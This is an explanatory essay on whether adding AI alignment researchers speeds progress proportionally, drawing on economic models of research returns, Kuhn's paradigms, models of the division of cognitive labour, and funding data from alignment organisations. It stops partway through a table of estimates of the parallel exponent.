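# Does more alignment research effort bring proportional progress?

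## What it means for progress to scale with researchers

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers design training methods that steer a model toward the behaviour its developers want. Others examine the internals of trained models to find out how they arrive at their answers, and some work on mathematical theories of agents and their goals. The field is young and still small compared with the rest of AI research. Its supporters have spent years trying to enlarge it by funding fellowships, founding organisations and, lately, using AI agents to do some of the research.

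People in the field disagree about how much progress extra researchers bring. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can count on at least twice the output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. If two teams write the same paper, they produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

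People disagree even about who counts as an alignment researcher. In the forum post *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, two people who work in AI safety argue that most of their colleagues' work bears only indirectly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They have low confidence about where exactly to draw the line. One commenter agreed that the field undervalues foundational work, but called it a serious error to infer that the incremental work most people do doesn't help. The distinction matters in practice because the number of people working in AI safety could double while the number working directly on superintelligent alignment stayed the same.

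### Speed, deadlines and side effects

"Does more effort help?" can mean at least three things. It can mean whether more researchers make the field progress faster. It can also mean whether they make it more likely that somebody has a solution before the AI systems that need it arrive, or whether the added effort does more good than harm once side effects are counted. People often argue past one another because they have different meanings in mind.

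Adding researchers can improve the odds of meeting a deadline without speeding up the work. Suppose ten groups each pursue a different idea, every idea takes fifteen years to work out, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding. One group alone gives the field a 10% chance of success. Ten groups give it 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, though none of them works any faster. But if the deadline is twelve years away, the chance of meeting it is zero however many groups there are.

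The 65% also depends on the ideas failing independently. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, ten groups are no more likely to succeed than one. Kidd (2023), who helps run MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, argues in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* for many teams working side by side. He asks for research agendas "with decorrelated failure modes" for this reason.

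In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the benefit of this work depends heavily on when people do it. One reason he gives is "serial depth", the length of the chain of steps that must be done in order. If a chain takes ten years, a researcher who joins two years before the deadline can contribute little to it.

Work meant to make AI systems safe can also make them more capable, a side effect called *capability spillover*. For instance, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also gives its developer a more useful product. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, criticizes researchers who defend such work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks that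 in most such cases the research does more harm than good because it uses up the time left to solve alignment.

New researchers could double the field's rate of progress and still leave it worse off. Suppose the field has ten years left and makes one unit of progress a year. New recruits double its speed, but spillovers from their work shorten the time left to four years. The field now finishes eight units instead of ten.

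### Returns to scale

Economists have a vocabulary for the question about speed. *Returns to scale* describe how much output changes when somebody multiplies the inputs, which for this subject means how much progress changes when research effort is multiplied by two, or ten. A common way to write it down is

rate of progress = constant × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers at work and λ (lambda) is the *parallel exponent*. The constant covers everything else that affects speed, such as the researchers' skill and the quality of their tools. The formula is a simplified form of one that the economist Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses to model how an economy produces new ideas.

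At λ = 1, returns are *proportional*, so twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. Between 0 and 1, returns are *diminishing*, so each additional researcher adds less than the one before. At λ = 0, adding researchers does not speed up progress.

| Number of researchers | Rate at λ = 1 | Rate at λ = 0.5 | Rate at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 2 times | 1.41 times | no change |
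| 10 times as many | 10 times | 3.16 times | no change |
| 100 times as many | 100 times | 10 times | no change |

The formula implies that a field needs 2^(1/λ) times as many people to finish a job of fixed size in half the time. That is twice as many at λ = 1, four times as many at λ = 0.5 and sixteen times as many at λ = 0.25, while at λ = 0 adding people does not speed up the work.

λ can also exceed 1, in which case returns are increasing. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a short review of studies of universities and countries, gives examples of all three patterns. One study of national research and development found increasing returns in more than two-thirds of its sample. Economics research at British universities showed constant returns, while American universities showed decreasing returns on average in a study that also counted teaching. AI Impacts calls the results preliminary.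 They also transfer poorly to alignment because the studies measured papers, citations and patents. A field can publish twice as many papers without being twice as close to solving its problem, and alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure how close they are.

The formula also assumes that the same exponent holds at every size of field, which Trammell thinks cannot be right. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They must find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers with today's tools could finish those rounds in ten minutes. He argues that a problem can absorb only so many researchers at any given time, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise this limit. A value of λ estimated from a field of a few hundred people may therefore not predict well what a million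 AI agents would achieve.

### Duplication and the emptying pond

Duplication is one of two different things that can make a growing field look less productive per head. When people working at the same time run the same experiment or pursue the same idea, the second copy adds little. Jones expects λ to fall below 1 for this reason.

The other is that problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Jones compares it to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch leaves the next one more difficult. It would happen to a lone angler too, given enough time, so it has nothing to do with crowding. Jones therefore gives it a separate exponent, φ (phi), which he applies to the stock of existing knowledge, A:

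rate of new ideas = constant × N^λ × A^φ

A negative φ means that past discoveries make new ones harder to find. At φ = −1, doubling knowledge halves what each researcher finds in a year. But φ can also be positive, because old results give later researchers something to build on. Jones calls this the "standing on shoulders" effect, and φ is the net effect of the two influences.

The two exponents are easy to confuse in the historical record. Suppose a field grows tenfold over a decade and its yearly results roughly triple. λ could be about 0.5, with problems no harder than before, or it could be 1, with each result now taking about three times the effort. These explanations have different implications for hiring. Doubling the staff today would double today's output if λ is 1, however much harder the problems have become, but would raise it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5.

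To tell them apart, somebody has to vary the number of researchers while holding the problem and the time fixed. The comparison is never that clean in human fields. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in the same period.

### Serial and parallel work

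*Parallel work* can be divided among people who work at the same time. *Serial work* has steps that must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about why software projects run late, gives the standard illustration. A farmer can bring in the wheat sooner by hiring more reapers, but bearing a child takes nine months, "no matter how many women are assigned".

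Brooks objected to estimating jobs in man-months, as managers did in his day. People now estimate alignment research in much the same way, using *person-years*, where one person-year is the work of one researcher for one year. Such units suit budgeting, since ten people for one year cost about as much as one person for ten. They are misleading measures of progress, because people and time are interchangeable only when workers can split the task and don't need to talk to one another. Most tasks can be divided, but doing so adds work, because someone must train the newcomers and everyone must keep everyone else informed. Among n workers, n(n − 1)/2 pairs may need to talk, so doubling a team from two to four raises the number of pairs from one to six.

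Alignment research presumably includes both parallel and serial work. Soares places observing how current systems behave at the parallel end, because many people can do it at once, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds at the serial end. If the serial part is large, hiring shortens only the parallel part, and the benefit of each further doubling of researchers shrinks toward zero.

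This sorting is less certain than it sounds. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objected that a preference for serial work assumes somebody knows how to allocate researchers' hours among problems. If that knowledge depends on the results of parallel work, the distinction between serial and parallel work becomes less clear. The objection seems fair, since people in the field still disagree about what the steps are.

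### Before and after a paradigm

Such a field is *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning it lacks a shared framework that settles what the problems are and what counts as solving them. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962). Kuhn used *paradigm* to mean a concrete scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

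Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. Some thought light was particles given off by objects, some thought it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and others thought the eye sent something out. Each school focused on the phenomena its own theory explained best. Because the schools shared no common beliefs, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and writers spent as much effort responding to rival schools as explaining nature.

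The study of electricity was in much the same state in the early eighteenth century, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. Experimenters couldn't tell which facts mattered. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because the effect looked mechanical rather than electrical. Then Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors produced a theory that covered nearly all the known effects. Electricians could now tell which experiments were worth doing. They stopped arguing over fundamentals and could build special equipment and study selected problems in detail.

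Kuhn called research on such a settled basis *normal science*. He likened it to puzzle-solving because the researcher has good reason to think a solution exists and can recognise one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, competing schools have little opportunity for collective progress before a paradigm exists, and even progress within one school is hard because so much effort goes into arguing with the others.

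For alignment, this seems at first to suggest poor returns. A manager cannot divide up a problem that nobody has agreed on, and a newcomer with their own ideas may start another school of thought without speeding up the existing ones. If somebody later finds the framework, this could change quickly. Another commenter on Soares's post expected that the field could then use an enormous amount of engineering talent in parallel on implementation and small improvements.

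Kidd draws the opposite lesson from the same premise. A pre-paradigmatic field needs more plans, he writes, and so more teams to pursue them. With most directions untried, two newcomers are unlikely to collide, and the pond is still full of fish. Kuhn's history offers this view some support. The theory that won in electricity grew out of one school among several, whose members thought of electricity as a fluid and so tried to bottle it. The result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and Franklin's success in explaining it did most to win people over. A field with fewer schools might have waited longer. (At least two investigators developed the jar independently, so duplication was already possible.)

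Kidd thinks the main limit on parallel work is the supply of *research leads*, people who can choose problems and direct others, as opposed to people who carry out a set project. If he is right, N in the formula should count only leads, and hiring a hundred engineers may barely increase it.

Kuhn reports that electrical research became more efficient once it had a paradigm. The same people achieved more, which corresponds to a larger constant in the formula. It is possible that λ was also lower beforehand, meaning that extra electricians would have added proportionally less in 1730 than in 1780, but Kuhn's history cannot be used to check this because it does not count electricians.

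### The positions

People who expect roughly proportional returns think alignment has far more good problems than researchers, so newcomers seldom duplicate others' work. Those who expect diminishing returns think each added researcher helps, but less than the one before, because newcomers' work overlaps and they compete for the same few supervisors. Others, including Soares, think the decisive part of the work is serial, so a large field would take nearly as long as a small one to finish it. Still others argue that added effort also speeds up dangerous AI, which cancels part or all of its benefit. Soares raises this worry too in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, where he writes that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. This last position is compatible with any value of λ, since someone could believe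 that doubling the number of researchers would exactly double progress and still oppose hiring them.

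## The case that more researchers bring proportionally more progress

People who expect proportional returns usually point to how small the field is. In the early 2020s perhaps 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. Important discoveries in other sciences have often taken thousands of researchers several decades. On this view, it would be surprising if so few alignment researchers had got far in so little time.

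The field's small size is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress proves the problem hopeless. It is a weaker argument for proportional returns, because a tiny field would make slow progress whether extra researchers helped a great deal or not at all. Supporters need some evidence that newcomers would find useful work that nobody is already doing.

### Work waiting for someone to do it

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the most specific claim of this kind. In its May 2025 research agenda, the team estimates that the number of alignment theorists could grow tenfold without anyone needing to invent new problems. It adds that researchers can work on most of the existing problems separately, because these do not depend on progress elsewhere.

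The team finds these problems by sketching a *safety case* for a proposed alignment method, which is the argument a developer would need to show that the method had worked. One proposed method is *debate*, in which developers train an AI system on an argument game designed so that honest, accurate answers win. The developer would have to defend four claims: that the system learned to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system will behave much the same once people use it, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

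The team tries to turn the gaps in each claim into problems that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist could work on without mastering the whole argument. For example, one group can look for ways to find the situations in which a model would behave badly, while another improves the rules of debate on the assumption that the first group will succeed.

If a field has 100 problems that can be solved independently and each takes one researcher a year, ten researchers need ten years and 100 researchers need one year. Progress is proportional to the number of researchers up to 100, and adding more doesn't speed it up.

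But the solutions have to fit together. A developer who can defend three of the four claims about debate is not three-quarters of the way to a safe system, so solving twice as many problems does not necessarily bring the field twice as close to its goal. The team also concedes that many problems on its published list are not yet concrete enough to work on.

Some evidence suggests that more people would do alignment research if someone funded them. In 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers from many disciplines. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries. He and his colleagues found about 100 of them very promising, but the fund was £13–17 million short of what it needed to support them. The fund later grew, and according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more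 than 60 projects, still fewer than the number of good proposals. However, the reviewers were judging plans, which may not produce results.

Money has since become easier to find. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking writes that there are now more promising projects than people to work on them. A recent $10 million grant from Coefficient Giving will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw other leading mathematicians into AI safety.

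These statements come from organisations trying to recruit, so they deserve somewhat less weight. Still, the organisations agree that useful projects are going undone, first for lack of money and then for lack of people.

Another argument for recruitment appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Suppose a researcher spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life. The researcher has then nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. The funder's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, suggests that such persuasion can succeed. About 60% listed a programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. (The funder ran the survey itself and found respondents partly through organisations that do this recruiting,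 so the figure may be too high.)

The survey cannot show that the friend's work will be worth as much as the researcher's own. The claim of "nearly doubled" rests on assuming that it will, which means assuming nearly proportional returns from the start.

### Many attempts at once

If alignment needs one approach that works, rather than solutions to hundreds of problems, more researchers would help by trying more approaches. Kidd argues for trying several at once, partly because the existing teams might not have enough years to work through one plan after another. He also thinks alignment organisations lose focus when they outgrow their research managers, so they should stay small and the field should grow mainly by adding teams.

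The earlier calculation for ten research groups works for any number of independent attempts. If each has a probability p of success, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to np when np is small, so doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles it. The next attempt always adds p(1 − p)^n, the chance that all the earlier ones fail and it succeeds.

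The table takes p to be 1%. The last column shows what happens if the attempts share an assumption that may be false.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, if independent | Chance if there is an even chance that no attempt of this kind can work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 49.1% |

If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one success, almost ten times as high. The small size of the field therefore supports the case for proportional returns, because when there are few attempts, the chance of success rises almost in proportion to their number. Going from 100 attempts to 200 adds only 23 percentage points, because by then somebody has probably already succeeded.

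Extra attempts can also bring success sooner. If each team has a 1% chance of making a breakthrough in any given year, one team would need 100 years on average, and ten teams would need about ten and a half. That speedup is very close to proportional (λ = 1). This result depends on a team being as likely to succeed in its first year as in its tenth, which people who think the decisive work is serial would deny.

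The last column keeps each attempt's overall chance at 1%, but supposes that all the attempts rest on something that has a 50% chance of being wrong. They might all assume, for instance, that methods which work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. If the assumption is right, each attempt has a 2% chance. The formula becomes

P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^n)

which can never pass 50%, however many people join.

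A small field can grow for a while before variety among its attempts matters much. With ten attempts, the shared assumption lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point, but with 200 it lowers it by more than 37 points. After those 200, one more attempt of the same kind would add less than 0.02 points, while an attempt that had the same 1% chance but did not need the assumption would add about 0.5.

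OpenAI makes a similar argument for funding outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project. One reason it gives is that today's dominant methods may not scale as the company expects, in which case outside work "uncorrelated" with them would matter most.

### Whether newcomers spread out

New researchers may all choose the same approach. Philosophers of science have built several models of how scientists divide themselves among approaches, a subject they call the *division of cognitive labour*.

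Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts from the eighteenth-century contest between two theories of combustion. The older theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier's new chemistry did without it. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston before the news arrives and all switch to Lavoisier's theory afterwards. Each chemist has acted reasonably, but at any given time nobody is developing the theory that is slightly behind.

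An invented example shows how much the division of researchers between theories can matter. Suppose theory A has a 60% chance of being right and theory B has a 40% chance. Each of ten chemists has an independent 30% chance of establishing the correct theory if they work on it. If all ten choose A, the community succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 58%. Adding ten more chemists to A would raise this to just under 60%. Moving one of the original ten to B instead would raise it to about 70%. The best split, with six on A and four on B, gives 83%.

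Kitcher suggests that ambition can spread scientists out even when their judgement of the evidence would not. In the example, a chemist who wants to be the one who makes the discovery has about a 6% chance if all ten work on A, but a 12% chance if they alone move to B. Others have the same reason to move until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody would gain by switching. Without anyone planning it, the community then has an 81% chance of making the discovery, which is close to the best possible.

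Ambition may do less to draw alignment researchers to unusual approaches than it does for chemists. A chemist expects credit for a discovery because other chemists can recognize it. If nobody can confirm that an unusual approach to alignment has worked, a newcomer may do better by joining a popular line of research, which already has colleagues, jobs and grants.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists choosing among many approaches, represented as points on a landscape whose height is scientific value. The scientists don't know the heights at first and learn them by exploring. Independent scientists ignore what others have found, "followers" are drawn to approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches. In the simulations, groups of followers did worse than groups of independent scientists,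 and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

This seems to be a strong argument for recruiting people who will pursue new approaches, but later work has weakened it. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions resulted from errors and that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributes the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices. In her own model, a mix of scientists who find promising areas and scientists who work them out in detail does help, though not under all conditions. If she is right, a newcomer who follows up someone else's idea can be as useful as one who brings a new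 idea, as long as the field has enough of both.

Kevin Zollman's 2010 model describes scientists who agree too soon. They choose between two methods, try the one that looks better, and learn from one another's results. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees those results at once, everyone may drop the method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would have shown it was better. Slower communication or some stubbornness keeps the method in use for longer. Adding scientists helps most if a few of them keep testing what the others have given up.

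A survey of these models, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, traces many of the benefits to differences among the scientists. None of the models was fitted to data from alignment research, so they can't give a value for λ. They do suggest that the same hundred recruits could add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what they work on.

Alignment researchers seem to crowd into the same problems. UK AISI says in its research agenda that people find it hard to tell which problems matter most, because the answer depends on what everyone else is doing. As a result, it says, they tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect important areas. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in June 2026, claims that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution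 is not a neutral judge, because it competes with those companies for staff and uses this claim to justify staying independent.

Resolution plans to pursue many approaches in parallel, none of which it considers highly likely to succeed alone. Unlike Kidd, it wants them inside one large organisation, with 40 to 80 staff within two years. It expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another, and it worries that separate organisations exchanging ideas every six months would do so very few times before superintelligence arrives.

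Zollman's model suggests that the close contact that lets ideas combine could also lead everyone to give up on the same approach at the same time. Resolution tries to guard against this uniformity by giving each research director substantial control over direction, culture and hiring. It is too new for anyone to know whether this will work.

### What newcomers would have to bring

Opponents of rapid growth doubt that more researchers would bring more variety. They argue that big communities reward conformity, and that newcomers to a confusing field attach themselves to existing research agendas. Supporters reply that ten thousand researchers could work in hundreds of separate organisations instead of forming one community. This reply addresses the worry about management better than the worry about variety of ideas, because people in separate organisations can still read the same papers, train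 under the same mentors and apply to the same funders.

MATS, the training programme that Kidd helps run, accepts that bringing in too many naive or overly deferential newcomers is a real concern. Kidd argues that newcomers should absorb their mentors' ways of thinking without deferring to them, and says that MATS participants have criticised their mentors' agendas in useful ways. This is encouraging, although criticising an agenda is a smaller step than starting a different one.

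The n in the formula also counts attempts, not people. If testing an approach properly takes a team of ten, a hundred recruits can make ten attempts, and at 1% each their chance of at least one success is 9.6%, not 63.4%. Returns can still be nearly proportional at that size, since twenty teams would have almost twice the chance of ten. Returns stop being proportional if the field cannot form more teams, for example because it has run out of people able to lead them. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $52 million of the total depends on a combination of how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs, which is some indication that funders take this limit seriously.

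A successful attempt is of little use if nobody can recognise it. Suppose 200 teams each have a 1% chance of finding a method that works, so that two succeed on average. If 5% of the failures also look like successes, the field will have about ten false solutions alongside the two real ones. A developer who picked one of these at random would have about a one-in-six chance of getting a method that works. Doubling the number of teams would double both the real and the false solutions, so the developer's odds would stay the same.

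This is a serious problem for alignment. Kidd notes that the field has less "ground truth" than most sciences, meaning fewer independent facts to check a result against. UK AISI's agenda points to one cause, which is that researchers experiment on current models but usually want to know whether a method will work on future ones.

Resolution hopes theory will help, since a mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes that experiments miss. But it expects its proofs to cover only simplified versions of the problem, so even a correct proof would need experiments to back it up.

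## The case that returns diminish with each addition

Each newcomer to a field can do useful work and still add less than the one before. The usual explanation is that researchers solve the easier problems first. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) introduces a series of essays that turn this idea into a formula, in which each doubling of total effort produces about the same amount of progress. The essays cover research of all kinds, including fusion power and medicine. One of their examples of a problem of unknown difficulty is writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to alignment.

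### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that researchers solve completely once they have put in a certain amount of effort, and not at all before then. For some jobs, such as giving every child a laptop, people can estimate that amount fairly well. For others, they can't estimate it even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range of effort, from X to 10X, has more than a 30% chance of containing the amount required.

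Somebody who knows this little has no strong reason to favour the range from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years over the range from 2,000 to 4,000. As a simple approximation, Cotton-Barratt gives every doubling the same probability. If x is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance that the field succeeds by the time it has spent z is

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

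where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the number of doublings from x to z, divided by the number from x to y.

Suppose alignment needs at least 100 person-years and at most 1,000,000. The two figures are about 13.3 doublings apart, so each doubling of total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Total effort (person-years) | Chance that it is enough | What one more person-year adds |
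|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.4% | 0.072 points |
| 300 | 11.9% | 0.036 points |
| 600 | 19.5% | 0.018 points |
| 1,200 | 27.0% | 0.009 points |

Increasing total effort from 150 to 300 person-years adds 7.5 points. Adding another 7.5 points takes 300 more person-years, for a total of 600. One more person-year adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where z is the total so far and x and y are fixed, so it adds half as much at 600 as at 300.

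Those odds apply before anyone starts work. If a field has spent 300 person-years without success, and would have recognised a solution, then the problem needs more than 300. Knowing this raises the value of the next person-year slightly, to 0.041 points after 300 person-years and 0.022 after 600, so the second figure is now a little over half the first.

These returns diminish even if researchers never get in one another's way. Suppose the field has spent 300 person-years without success and has ten years left. With 100 researchers it has an 18% chance of succeeding in time, with 200 it has 25%, and with 1,000 it has 44%. The first 100 people add 18 percentage points, the second 100 add 7, and the next 800 add about 18 between them. λ is 1 throughout, since 200 researchers do in five years what 100 do in ten. The field's speed therefore grows in proportion to its size, while its chance of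 meeting the deadline grows by less with each added researcher.

This result depends on the range of effort that the problem might need. If alignment certainly needs at least 10,000 person-years, going from 300 to 600 doesn't raise the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar project, which combines a problem of unknown difficulty with a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units. Nobody can finish the project with less than that, but the chance of success may rise quickly beyond it. The problem may also be impossible to solve with any amount of effort.

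### A field of many problems

Alignment may be a collection of problems instead of a single one. Cotton-Barratt argues that the same pattern would then appear in the field's actual results, as well as in its odds of success. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one person-year each, ten that take about ten and ten that take about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest spend about 10 person-years on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before but brings the same benefit, if hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones.

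Because researchers can't always tell which problems are easy, Cotton-Barratt also considers a field that divides its effort equally among all its unsolved problems. He takes 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. Returns still diminish, but more slowly, because each solved problem frees effort for those that remain. He suspects the slower decline is an artefact of the model, since real fields usually find new questions as they work.

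The assumption that hard problems are worth no more than easy ones seems doubtful for alignment. If a problem that takes 100 times as long is also worth 100 times as much, the benefit grows in proportion to effort. Cotton-Barratt also warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty can lie in one sub-question, so progress on the others helps very little.

Under the logarithmic rule, a field whose resources grow exponentially should produce results at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had followed this pattern. Drug approvals in the United States have also come at a steady pace while spending has risen exponentially. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) reports that publications have grown much faster than knowledge, and attributes about 91% of the knowledge to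 about 9% of scientific output.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because results would also arrive at a steady pace if the extra researchers contributed nothing, which could happen if each discovery had to wait for the one before it. Cotton-Barratt also expects the rule to break down at the beginning and end of a field, with returns probably better than logarithmic early on.

### Research as a series of draws

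Research employment in the United States rose sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) explains this by treating each new idea as a random draw from a pool of possible techniques. People use only the best technique found so far, so a new idea helps only if it is better. These ideas vary in quality, whereas the attempts in the previous section either succeed or fail.

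If n ideas all come from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the best of them, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The hundredth idea has a 1% chance and the two-hundredth has a 0.5% chance. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of improvements:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) derives, in an earlier version of the theory, that improvements grow with the logarithm of the number of ideas. A hundred ideas produce about 5.2 improvements on average, 200 produce 5.9 and 400 produce 6.6, so each doubling adds about 0.7. Returns diminish this way even though nobody in the model picks the easy ideas first.

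The size of the improvements depends on how common exceptional ideas are. The best of n ideas usually has about the quality that only one idea in n exceeds. If quality has an *exponential tail*, the chance that an idea exceeds quality q is e^(−q) in suitable units. Setting this chance equal to 1/n gives a quality of about ln n for the best idea. If quality has a *Pareto tail*, the chance is q^(−α), and the best idea's quality is about n^(1/α). A smaller α means that exceptional ideas are more common.

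| Number of ideas | Best idea, exponential tail | Best idea, Pareto tail with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |

A hundred times as many ideas doubles the quality of the best one under an exponential tail and raises it tenfold under a Pareto tail with α = 2. At α = 1, quality would rise a hundredfold, in proportion to the number of ideas. Kortum's model requires a Pareto tail because otherwise a constant flow of patents would not produce steady percentage growth in productivity. Nobody has measured the tail for alignment ideas. People who think one insight could outweigh everything else in the field are in effect assuming a Pareto tail with a small α.

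*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes another way for quality to grow faster than logarithmically. If ideas are ingredients that people can include or leave out, N ingredients make 2^N recipes. The best of 2^N draws from an exponential tail grows like ln(2^N), or about 0.69N, so quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients.

However, Jones's result requires researchers to evaluate every recipe, and twenty ingredients already make about a million combinations. That may be reasonable for an economy over centuries, but it is hard to imagine for alignment, where testing one combination of methods could take a team months.

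Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. Suppose researchers can identify the most promising ideas and try them first, and each idea is worth half as much as the one before. If the first is worth 1, their total value can never exceed 2. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes this kind of bounded progress, but warns that explanations based on low-hanging fruit largely assume their conclusion.

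### Fewer results per researcher

Economists have tried to measure how returns change in real fields. Many of them use an equation called the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and I is the research input. θ (theta) is a constant, and λ is the parallel exponent, which reflects duplication. β (beta) measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder as the technology improves. Dividing both sides of the earlier equation for new ideas by A gives this one, so β equals 1 − φ.

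In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They look at computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year.

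"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the growth rate for chips from Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It adds up research spending by some 40 semiconductor companies and equipment makers, and divides the total by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

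Research productivity also fell for crop yields, by about 5% a year, and in more than 85% of the firms sampled. For the American economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The estimates all show a decline, but its size depends heavily on which research spending is counted. For chips, a narrow measure of relevant research gives an eightfold fall, while counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall.

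These figures do not separate crowding from difficulty. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. If λ were 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers would produce only 8.7 times as much effective research, and the decline attributed to harder ideas would be 8.7-fold. At λ = 0.5, that decline would be about fourfold. Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on the right value, and mention one economist who considered values above 1.

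They also suggest that λ may be lower over short periods, since doubling research within a year could cause a lot of duplication that gradual growth would avoid. This is similar to Trammell's point that a problem can absorb only so many researchers at once. It matters for alignment because the field grew about thirtyfold in a decade, by the previous section's estimates, while chip research took more than four decades to grow 18-fold.

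### Estimates of the parallel exponent

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) try to estimate λ and β separately, using data on the American economy, the chess program Stockfish and four other areas of software. The ranges in the first two rows below are rough calculations from the paper's standard errors.

| Field | Measure of research input | Best estimate of λ | 90% range |
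|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Spending divided by wages | 1.33 | about 0 to 2.7 |
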